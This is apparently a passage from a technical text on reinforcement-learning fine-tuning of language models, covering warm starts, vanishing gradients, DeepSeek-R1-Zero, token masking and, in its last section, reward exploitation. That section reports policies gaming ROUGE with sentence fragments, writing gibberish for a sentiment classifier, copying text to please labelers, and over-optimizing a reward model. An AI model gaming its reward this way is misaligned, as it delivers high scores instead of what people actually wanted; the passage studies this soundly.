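| Cross-entropy | 13.01 | 17.74 | 27.80 |
| Own words in prefixes | 12.18 | 20.12 | 28.16 |
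| MIXER | 16.22 | 20.73 | 29.16 |

In translation, the method without a reward gained 2.4 points and MIXER gained 3.0, so most of MIXER's improvement may have come from training on the model's own output. Headline generation gives better evidence that the reward helped, because the same method lowered the score there while MIXER raised it by 3.2 points. On two of the three tasks, MIXER with greedy decoding also beat the other methods with beam search, which is several times slower than greedy decoding.

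Ranzato and colleagues found that training from random parameters failed to get going with plain REINFORCE, and also when they combined the two losses without the gradual schedule. Both failures support the need for a trained start, but they don't much help to show whether a trained model also needs the schedule. Ranzato and colleagues considered the schedule important on all three tasks, though they gave no scores for a trained model without it. The trained start has stayed in use longer than the schedule has. For example, OpenAI's summarization models and DeepSeek's reasoning models start from a trained model but apply reinforcement learning to complete texts from the first update.

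### Vanishing gradients

Even a pretrained model may get no useful signal from the reward, because it may not attempt the task. Given a story and a question about it, the model may simply continue the story, and all its continuations then earn about the same low score. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient is close to zero in this situation. Let $V(x)$ be the policy's expected reward on prompt $x$, and let $\sigma(x)$ be the standard deviation of the reward across the texts it writes for that prompt. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

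$$\left\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\right\| \le 6\, T\, \gamma(x)\, \sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

where $T$ is the length of the text and $\gamma(x)$ measures how strongly a small change in the parameters can move the logits at any position. The expected reward does not appear on the right-hand side. A policy whose texts all score 0.1 therefore gets as little gradient as one whose texts all score 1, although it has far more to learn.

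REINFORCE with $V(x)$ as the baseline multiplies each text's gradient by $R(x,y) - V(x)$. If nearly every text scores close to $V(x)$, nearly every multiplier is close to zero.

The real gradient can be much smaller than the bound. For example, a text might be one token long, with a reward of 1 for one choice and 0 for all others. If the policy picks the rewarded token with probability $p$, then $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the average update to that token's logit is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is $\sigma^2$. When $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the factor $\sigma^{2/3}$ in the bound shrinks by a factor of about 6, but the actual update shrinks by a factor of 250.

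Sampling more answers per prompt does not solve this problem, even though a larger group may include an answer with a different score. The theorem concerns the average gradient over all possible samples, so more sampling only measures a tiny gradient more accurately. PPO has the same problem. Adam does not remove it, because Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and prompts with varied rewards still dominate that gradient. In supervised training, by contrast, the gradient need not vanish while the correct text is still unlikely.

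Razin and colleagues looked for affected prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks from Ramamurthy and colleagues. They sampled ten texts per prompt from two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the seven datasets, many prompts had rewards that were low and nearly constant. Two of these were NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about stories, and ToTTo, where it describes a table in one sentence. Both look quite different from the models' pretraining text.

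On these datasets, PPO mostly changed the rewards of prompts whose rewards had varied from the start. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread of rewards and how much its reward later changed was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for supervised training. On ToTTo, it was 0.46 for PPO and 0.16 for supervised training. PPO also fell further behind supervised training on datasets with more prompts whose rewards initially varied little.

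Poor exploration could also explain this pattern, since the gradient estimate is poor when the policy rarely samples a good text. To separate the two causes, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels for each example. Then, for some examples, they rewarded only a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning still could not reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly.

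They also proved that, for a simplified linear model, the training time for reinforcement learning grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$, while supervised training needs time proportional to at most $\ln(1/\sigma)$. Reducing $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the lower bound for reinforcement learning by 10,000 and the upper bound for supervised training by three.

Razin and colleagues found that raising the learning rate, changing the softmax temperature or adding an entropy bonus did not improve the training reward over the default settings. A short supervised phase before PPO did improve it, consistent with Ramamurthy and colleagues' earlier results from warm-starting models on these tasks. On NarrativeQA, after supervised training on only 1% of the labeled examples for 40% of the usual steps, PPO reached 96% of the training reward it achieved after a full supervised phase.

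Supervised training improved the models directly and also made the PPO that followed more effective. The improvement during PPO was roughly 5 to 18 times larger after a supervised phase than without one, and fewer prompts had nearly constant rewards. The models were small, however, and none of the rewards came from human preferences.

### Supervised summaries and human preferences

A supervised phase also affects which strategy reinforcement learning strengthens. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. One version went directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with a reward model based on 60,000 human comparisons. Another learned from reference summaries before the same kind of reinforcement learning. Both versions began as trained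 language models, so the comparison tests only the extra supervised phase.

The average of three ROUGE scores favored the combination on both datasets:

| Training after pretraining | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 20.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 11.2 | 28.7 |
| Supervised only | 11.9 | 31.1 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 12.5 | 31.6 |

Human labelers preferred the model with reinforcement learning only to the combined model on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles, even though the combined model scored higher on ROUGE. Its higher scores are not surprising, because ROUGE measures overlap with reference summaries, which is close to what the supervised phase teaches.

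The labelers preferred the same model to the human-written references on 96% of posts and 84% of articles, which made Ziegler and colleagues doubt that the labelers were judging the intended kind of quality. The results were also noisy. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 comparisons beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

Still, the labelers had a good reason for their preference. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset for statements that the source did not support. The model fine-tuned only with reinforcement learning was accurate on 26 posts and 29 articles, compared with 11 and 20 for the combined model, mainly because it copied whole sentences. The pretrained model already copied some of the time and was accurate when it did, so reinforcement learning could increase how often it copied. The supervised model had learned to paraphrase, often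 inaccurately, and the combined model, which started from it, continued to do so.

OpenAI always fine-tuned InstructGPT on human demonstrations, for about 13,000 prompts, before applying PPO. It compared models fine-tuned with one or two passes through the demonstrations and with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text mixed in. In human ratings after PPO, only the 10% mixture stood out, and OpenAI concluded that the result was not very sensitive to these choices. Every model had been trained on demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether PPO would have worked without them.

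### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In the best-known test of skipping supervised fine-tuning, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the resulting model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek suspected that training on human solutions would limit the model's exploration, partly because people often leave out the steps where they check or reconsider their work.

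For each question, the model wrote 16 responses and GRPO compared them. The prompt specified reasoning followed by an answer, each inside its own tags. Simple rules gave one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

R1-Zero shows that reinforcement learning can work without supervised fine-tuning, but it started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. That model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a large amount of mathematics and code. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this training exposed the model to many examples of reasoning and enabled it to write plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

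The starting accuracy shows how much this helped. If a model solves a problem in 15.6% of attempts, a group of 16 answers has about a 93% chance of including at least one correct one. Real problems vary in difficulty, but many must have produced mixed rewards from the beginning. Near the start of training, the model solved roughly 55% of problems in the MATH benchmark's hardest category.

During reinforcement learning, the model came to use words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often, and its answers grew much longer. DeepSeek highlighted a sudden rise in "wait" after step 8,000 as a sign of a new way of reasoning. But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, which may have contributed to the rise.

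The base model may also have learned indirectly from other strong systems, because some of the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI models. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates, its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This suggests that reinforcement learning from a base model doesn't require text from earlier reasoning models, though ordinary chatbot answers may still have helped.

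DeepSeek first tried smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, and DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a large enough model. But Qwen2-Math had only 7 billion parameters, so mathematical pretraining probably matters too.

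### The return of a supervised phase

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Its base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages, and the reward did not penalize mixing them. R1-Zero was also weak at following instructions and at general writing tasks. When training R1, DeepSeek brought back a small supervised phase, which it called a cold start. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that this was mainly to improve users' experience, so the change was not a fix for failed reinforcement learning.

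R1-Zero itself supplied the raw material. DeepSeek sampled its solutions to thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, and a language model used these as examples for rewriting more. People then checked the results. DeepSeek trained the original base model on this collection and afterward applied reinforcement learning:

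| Stage | Instruction following (IF-Eval) | AIME 2024 | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 46.6 | 77.9 | 50.0 |
| Base model after cold start | 71.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 74.0 | 63.5 |
| Final R1 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 65.9 |

Between the last two rows, the model went through a second supervised phase with about 800,000 examples and a second round of reinforcement learning.

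The cold start accounts for most of the improvement in instruction following. It also raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero had made through reinforcement learning alone. The cold start used only a few thousand examples, but they came from a model that had already gone through compute-intensive reinforcement learning.

The results in mathematics were mixed. After its first round of reinforcement learning, the new model still scored four points below R1-Zero on AIME. The final R1 beat R1-Zero by about two points on AIME, but it scored 78.8% on problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where R1-Zero scored 88.1%. The comparison is uneven because DeepSeek used about 101,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero and 41,000 to train R1.

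The supervised phase didn't prevent language mixing either. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the same cold-start data began mixing languages again during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek therefore added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This kept the language consistent, while mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

For smaller models, supervised training on a stronger model's answers worked much better than reinforcement learning from the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* tested both on Qwen2.5-32B. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after only supervised training on the 800,000 examples prepared for R1.

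### How much supervised data is enough

The supervised phase can be quite small if it only has to teach a model how to structure its answers. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) tested this with OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. Minimal supervision on answer structure was enough, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. The paper suggests, but did not test, that larger models may need even less supervision.

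A model may need some supervised training to learn an unfamiliar format. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trained a model to build a database of facts and consult it while reasoning. Reinforcement learning from the base model failed, even with a special prompt and rewards for correct formatting. The model rarely produced valid database operations and reverted to using what it had already learned. Rewarding a format can't teach it if the model almost never produces it, a problem Razin and colleagues described.

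The supervised phase could still end early. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, models that started reinforcement learning from earlier supervised checkpoints scored lower at first but improved quickly and finished at about the same level as those with more supervised training.

Learning the format was not enough for a weaker model with poor rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied Llama 3.2 3B in three settings: few training problems, noisy rewards, and substitute rewards that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. The model learned substantially from reinforcement learning only after supervised training on written reasoning. Supervised training on final answers alone was not enough. Continued pretraining increased the benefit but couldn't replace the reasoning examples. The difference from the OLMo result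 may come from the rewards, since a reliable check can correct faulty reasoning that a noisy one leaves in place. But the two studies also used different models, so this explanation is uncertain.

Developers can also prepare a model through mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) measured its effect in experiments where the researchers controlled all the training data. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning outperformed reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on difficult problems unlike those in training. The study also varied how often rare contexts appeared in pretraining. Models needed some exposure to a context before they could apply their reasoning to it, but a small amount was enough.

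## Masking unlikely tokens

A trained start puts most of a policy's probability on sensible tokens, but the softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Action masking does. At each step, the program forbids most of the vocabulary, rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they sum to one, and samples from those. If $\mathcal{M}(s)$ is the set of allowed tokens in state $s$, the masked policy is

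$$\tilde{\pi}_\theta(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)/Z(s) & \text{if } a \in \mathcal{M}(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{M}(s)} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

In code, this amounts to setting the logits of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity before the softmax.

A good mask makes exploration much easier. Suppose a policy samples uniformly from 10,000 words, only one of which is right, and a mask keeps 20 words including that one. The mask raises the right word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.05. The average policy-gradient update to a word is proportional to its probability, so the update to the right word becomes about 500 times larger. But if the mask leaves out the right word, the policy can never sample it.

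### Eliminating commands in text games

*Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush et al., 2018) applied the idea to Zork, a text adventure from the late 1970s in which the player types commands such as "open mailbox". Each action was a whole command. The largest action set had 1,227 commands, most of which make no sense in a given scene. The game rejects these with messages such as "you cannot take that". A rejection arrives immediately, while points may arrive many moves later, so an agent can learn which commands to avoid sooner than which ones to choose.

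Their system trains two networks. One estimates the future reward of each command, and the other predicts from the description of the scene whether the game will reject it. The system removes a command only if the lower end of the prediction's confidence interval is above a threshold, which was 0.6 in the experiments. It would remove a command with a prediction of 0.9 ± 0.2, where the lower end is 0.7, but keep one with 0.9 ± 0.4, where it is 0.5. Subtracting a penalty for each rejected command would be simpler, but the agent would waste moves on commands that don't work.

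In one quest with 215 commands, the agent did much better with elimination than without it, and about as well as an agent restricted to 35 relevant commands chosen by hand. In the full game, it scored 16 of 350 points with all 1,227 commands, compared with 8.8 for an earlier agent with about 500 commands. It scored 39 with only the 131 commands needed to finish the game, so the large action space still lowered the score considerably, even with elimination.

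Later agents did as well on the full game without elimination. *Comprehensible Context-driven Text Game Playing* (2019) reached 40 points, and *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction* (2019) reached a comparable score with the 131 commands in about half the training steps. Full-game scores also depend on the rest of each agent's design, so the quest is better evidence for elimination.

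### A mask from a pretrained model

Ordinary text generation has no game to reject a bad token. In *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning*, Martin, Quispe and colleagues (2021) used a pretrained language model to choose the allowed words instead. Their method, TrufLL, trains a policy from random parameters. The policy receives a picture and an answer and must write a question that leads a separate question-answering model to that answer.

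For photographs, the vocabulary had 14,810 words. At each step, GPT-2 took 100 example questions and the new question so far, and computed a probability for every word. The program kept only the words with a probability above 0.0075, so at most 133 remained, and the policy chose among them. GPT-2 had only text as input, not the picture, so it could rule out ungrammatical words, but the policy had to learn from the reward which of the plausible words suited the picture.

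The table gives the share of questions that led to the intended answer. The second task used artificial scenes, and a smaller language model supplied the mask.

| Training | Photographs, 14,810 words | Artificial scenes, 86 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| PPO from random parameters | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| The same, with a KL penalty toward the pretrained model | 0.01 | 0.17 |
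| TrufLL | 0.34 | 0.48 |

On photographs, PPO learned almost nothing without the mask, but with it performed nearly as well as supervised training. A KL penalty based on the same pretrained model did not help, probably because it discourages odd words but still lets a random policy choose them. Human judges found TrufLL's language about as good as the supervised model's, though its questions fitted the pictures less well.

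Of four rules for choosing which words to keep, always keeping the ten most likely scored highest on the artificial scenes, at 0.52, but produced by far the least natural language. A fixed number lets in poor words wherever only two or three would fit, while a probability threshold varies the number of words with the context.

The main drawback is that the policy still depends on the mask after training. A forbidden word has zero probability, so its logit gets no gradient and the policy never learns to avoid it. Martin and colleagues tried to remove this dependence by sampling from the masked policy but training a policy over the whole vocabulary, with a correction for the difference. With a mask model trained on questions from the task, removing the mask at test time lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.50 on the artificial scenes and from 0.35 to 0.07 on photographs. On photographs, the unmasked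 policy put only 8% of its probability on words the mask would have allowed.

### NLPO

NLPO (Natural Language Policy Optimization), which Ramamurthy and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes the mask from the policy itself and needs no second pretrained model. It adds a masking step to PPO:

1. The system keeps a copy of the policy, called the masking policy, whose only job is to choose the allowed tokens.
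2. In each state, the system ranks the tokens by their probability under the copy and keeps the smallest set whose total probability exceeds a limit $p$. This rule is known as top-p, or nucleus, sampling.
3. It sets the current policy's probability for every other token to zero, rescales the rest, and samples the next token.
4. When the texts are finished, PPO updates the policy and the critic as usual, with a KL penalty in the reward.
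5. After every $\mu$ updates, the system replaces the copy with the current policy.

Suppose the text so far is "The film was" and the policy has changed a little since the last refresh:

| Next token | Copy | Running total | Current policy | Masked, $p = 0.9$ | Masked, $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| good | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| fun | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0 |
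| fine | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0 |
| dull | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| all others | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

At $p = 0.9$, the running total passes the limit at the fourth token. Those four tokens have a total probability of 0.92 under the current policy, so dividing each of their probabilities by 0.92 gives the masked probabilities. At $p = 0.1$, only "great" would remain, with a masked probability of 1.

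This kind of mask helps exploration much less than TrufLL's. At $p = 0.9$, the allowed tokens hold at least 90% of the probability just after a refresh, so masking makes no token more than about 1.11 times as likely. It would hardly help a random policy, because if the policy chose evenly among 14,810 words, the mask would keep more than 13,300 of them.

The mask can keep unlikely tokens out of the sampled texts. If the forbidden tokens have a total probability of 5% at each step, about 91% of 48-token texts sampled without the mask contain at least one. Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest that the copy used for masking also provides a more relevant constraint than the KL penalty, because the copy has already learned something from the reward, while the penalty ties the policy to the model from before reinforcement learning.

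### Results on film reviews

Their most detailed test used a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, which had to continue film reviews as positively as possible for 48 tokens. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Before training, the model scored 0.489 for sentiment. PPO raised the score to 0.602 with a perplexity of 33.82, and NLPO with $p = 0.9$ raised it to 0.611 with a perplexity of 33.83. Lower perplexity here means more natural text, so the two methods produced about equally natural text. The standard deviations of the sentiment scores over five runs were 0.012 for PPO and 0.023 for NLPO, so the difference of 0.009 could easily be chance.

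A separate set of runs varied $p$. At $p = 1$ the mask allows every token, so NLPO is the same as PPO. That row comes from a companion experiment in which NLPO scores the same 0.637 at $p = 0.9$.

| $p$ | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.579 | 32.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.588 | 32.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.588 | 32.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.619 | 32.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.637 | 32.67 |
| 1 (PPO) | 0.605 | 33.50 |

Tight masks clearly lowered the score. The 0.032-point lead over PPO at $p = 0.9$ is larger than the lead in the main comparison, but it is the best result from eight combinations of $p$ and $\mu$, so it probably overstates the benefit. The refresh interval affected the score about as much as $p$. The score was 0.637 with a refresh every 20 updates, 0.594 with one after every update, and 0.603 with one every 50.

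Human raters scored NLPO and PPO almost the same. They rated 100 continuations from each method, with three raters for each text, and gave NLPO 3.61 for sentiment and 3.49 for coherence, compared with 3.58 and 3.46 for PPO. Neither difference was statistically significant. When both methods followed a supervised phase, the raters gave NLPO a small but significant lead in sentiment, 3.73 to 3.64, while the classifier scored PPO slightly higher, 0.626 to 0.620.

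Ramamurthy and colleagues report that NLPO beat PPO on automated metrics in all seven tasks of their benchmark when both followed supervised training. On film reviews, the gain was very small. This may be partly because every method in that test, including PPO, chose each token from only the 50 most likely, so PPO already had a kind of mask.

### Masks from a poor policy

Taking the mask from the policy is risky when the policy is bad at the task. If the right token has a probability of 0.02 under the copy, it will usually fall outside the allowed set. The policy then can't sample it, so the reward can't reinforce it. Refreshing the copy may not help, because training has meanwhile made some allowed tokens more likely and the right one even less likely by comparison. Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that a mask with no prior knowledge of the task will eliminate actions it should keep.

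Their results on CommonGen, where a model has to write a sentence using a given set of concepts, fit this warning. The pretrained T5 model did poorly at this task. Without a supervised phase, NLPO's sentences used fewer of the concepts than PPO's under five of the six reward functions tested. When the reward was CIDEr, the word-overlap score also used for captions, NLPO covered 49.6% of the concepts and PPO 80.1%. NLPO also had a lower CIDEr score, 3.96 compared with PPO's 6.88.

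After a supervised phase, both methods covered 96% to 98% of the concepts under every reward and never differed by more than 0.4 points. The comparison doesn't show which tokens the masks removed, so something else in NLPO may have contributed to the poor results. Still, NLPO did badly only when its mask came from a weak starting model.

### Sharing the sampler's mask with the trainer

Some smaller projects used NLPO. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024), for example, used it for a paraphrasing system that searches for edge cases. The best-known reasoning systems of 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, DAPO and VAPO, used PPO or GRPO without it. Such a mask is less necessary with a strong pretrained model, because the model already puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens.

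Masks returned in late 2025 for a different purpose, which DeepSeek (2025) explains in its report on DeepSeek-V3.2. Top-p sampling helps during training by keeping extremely unlikely tokens out of the texts the model learns from. But the program that generates the texts then uses a smaller vocabulary than the program that trains on them, which makes training unstable.

The problem arises because PPO and GRPO use one batch of texts for several updates. To correct for changes in the policy since sampling, they weight each token by its probability under the policy being trained, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. In the film example, the sampler draws "great" with probability 0.50, while the trainer, using the full vocabulary, computes 0.46. The ratio is therefore 0.92 before training has changed the policy. If the same happened at each of 100 tokens, the ratio for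 the whole text would be about 0.0002.

DeepSeek therefore saves the set of tokens that the sampler allowed at each step, $\mathcal{T}_t$, and applies the same mask in training:

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\tilde{\pi}_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, \mathcal{T}_t)}{\tilde{\pi}_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, \mathcal{T}_t)}$$

Apart from small numerical differences between the two programs, the ratio is now 1 until the policy changes. The mask comes from the same policy that wrote the text, whereas NLPO used a delayed copy of the policy to choose its mask. DeepSeek found that top-p sampling with the saved mask kept the model's language consistent during training. But DeepSeek also used a reward for language consistency and gave no separate figures for the mask, so it's unclear how much the mask contributed.

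Work from 2026 treats the mismatch as a standard problem with several possible fixes. *Stale but Stable* (2026) attributes the same technique to MAI-Thinking-1, a Microsoft AI (2026) model with one trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active at a time. The paper's own experiments avoid the mismatch by sampling from the full vocabulary without truncation. This is simpler, but it allows very unlikely tokens to be sampled again, and the paper does not compare the accuracy of the two approaches.

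*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead recommends that the sampler report the distribution it actually drew each token from. In the example, it would report 0.50 for "great" rather than 0.46. This makes the denominator correct, but training still gets no samples of the forbidden tokens, so the model learns nothing directly about them.

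*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) applies a much looser mask. It removes a token only if its probability is less than about 2.3 millionths of the most likely token's. With "great" at 0.46, the cutoff would be about one in a million, so "dull" would easily survive. The mask is meant to remove the extreme tail, where numerical differences between the sampler and the trainer are most damaging.

Hard masks similar to those in Zork are still useful when a program knows exactly which choices are valid. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026), a model first picks a conversational strategy from a fixed list and then writes what to say. While the model writes the strategy's name, a mask allows only tokens that can lead to a valid name. The training program computes the strategy's old and new probabilities over the same allowed tokens, and uses the full vocabulary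 for the rest of the text.

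## How policies exploit the reward

Starting from a trained model and applying a mask both restrict which texts a policy samples, but they don't correct the scores those texts receive. Every reward for text only approximates something harder to measure. A text can score well because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and training makes both kinds of text more likely.

Suppose a scorer is accurate on ordinary texts, whose scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but gives one text in 10,000 a score of 10 regardless of its quality. If we sample 100 texts and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling), there is a 99% chance that the winner is a good text. If we sample 100,000, the winner is almost certainly one of the overrated texts, so the scorer no longer helps us find good ones. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem, because once the policy has sampled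 an overrated text, the next update makes similar texts more common.

Text leaves much room for such errors. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style, the policy wrote 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about $10^{113}$ continuations. Their reward model learned from as few as 5,000 human comparisons, all between texts that a language model had written. The reward model also scores every other string of tokens, and its training did little to make those scores reliable.

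Even unlimited human comparisons of the starting policy's texts wouldn't fully solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model learns the parameters that best fit human preferences on those texts. Unless the model can represent those preferences exactly, different parameters will usually fit better on the texts the policy writes later.

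### Word-overlap scores

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarize news articles. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with the human reference in the same order, with gaps allowed. They compared supervised training, reinforcement learning starting from the supervised model, and a weighted mixture of the two losses. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model wrote each one.

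| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores wrote by far the least readable summaries. Its summary of an article about a Formula One race scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's, but ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." and "In 11 races." ROUGE counts the words a summary shares with the reference, whether or not they form sentences, so a fragment that matches a few of those words can raise the score. When Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

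The mixture kept a little over half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and received the best ratings for readability and relevance. Its supervised term still trains the model to assign high probability to human text, which ROUGE doesn't measure. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reanalyzed the same ratings and found that a language model's score tracked readability better than ROUGE did, but relevance less well.

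### A sentiment classifier

A learned scorer can fail more severely. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then used its output to reward positive continuations of excerpts from novels. Without the KL penalty, the policy continued different excerpts with the same string, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its average score corresponded to a 99.97% probability of being positive. The classifier was trained on real reviews, so it had not been trained to distinguish a positive review from a list of words that positive reviews contain.

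A bonus for varied output didn't help. The policy produced a wider range of gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", and reached the same average score.

The classifier's score was a poor measure of what labelers preferred, even when the penalty kept the text fluent. Labelers preferred a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to one trained on the classifier's score 77% of the time. A positive product review differs from a happy passage in a novel, and no constraint on fluency can correct for that difference.

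### Summaries that copy

Using human judgment as the reward removes that mismatch, but the policy can still learn the labelers' habits. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiments, the model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning copied 71% of its sentences whole from the source on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The model that learned from human summaries before reinforcement learning copied 6% and 30%.

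Labelers usually preferred the copying model's summaries even to human-written ones. The instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers also looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. Quality control was weak, too. On Reddit posts, a researcher and a labeler picked the same summary out of four roughly 40% of the time. Two researchers did so 61% of the time, and chance would give 25%.

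The policy copied selectively. It copied the first three words of a Reddit post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". The pretrained model also skipped greetings, so the policy may not have learned this from the reward. A program that copied the first three sentences beat the trained model in 55% of comparisons on posts and 60% on articles.

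Later work suggests that the labelers were less careless than these results imply. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely. When choosing between two summaries, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These labelers still preferred the opening three sentences of news articles to the reference summaries. In 20 of 143 comparisons, they rated the opening sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. The researchers read those 20 cases and found that 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 included information that wasn't in the article. The references came from "highlights" on news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. So the labelers' preference for copied text in news was partly a sound judgment that the references were bad.

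Copying also stopped increasing with the better labels. Stiennon and colleagues measured how much of each summary's wording came from the post. The share was 61.4% for their pretrained 6.7-billion-parameter model, 48.9% after supervised training and 46.0% after reinforcement learning. However, their policy started from a supervised model, so the better labels may not fully explain the result.

### The reversed reward

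An accident at OpenAI separated the job of the reward from that of the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug while reorganizing their code, and it flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty as well. Presumably the two reversals canceled for the penalty, because the policy still stayed close to natural language. In effect, it maximized

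$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The task was to write positive continuations, and labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. The policy soon wrote only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to halt an assembly line.

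The policy in the classifier experiment wrote gibberish because there was no penalty, even though the reward favored the right kind of text. Here the penalty worked but the reward was reversed, so the policy wrote fluent text of the worst kind. The penalty keeps the output readable but doesn't control whether the content is what anyone wanted. Fluent failures can also be harder to catch, since a simple check for garbled text would miss them.

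### The over-optimization curve

Stiennon and colleagues measured how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before the reward model stopped being useful. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, the preference rate that the reward model predicted kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell, until the two were anti-correlated.

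The most heavily optimized policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the supervised model, compared with 14 to 18 for the finished models. Summaries had at most 48 tokens, so the divergence was at least 5.2 per token. This means a typical token was about 180 times as likely under this policy as under the supervised model.

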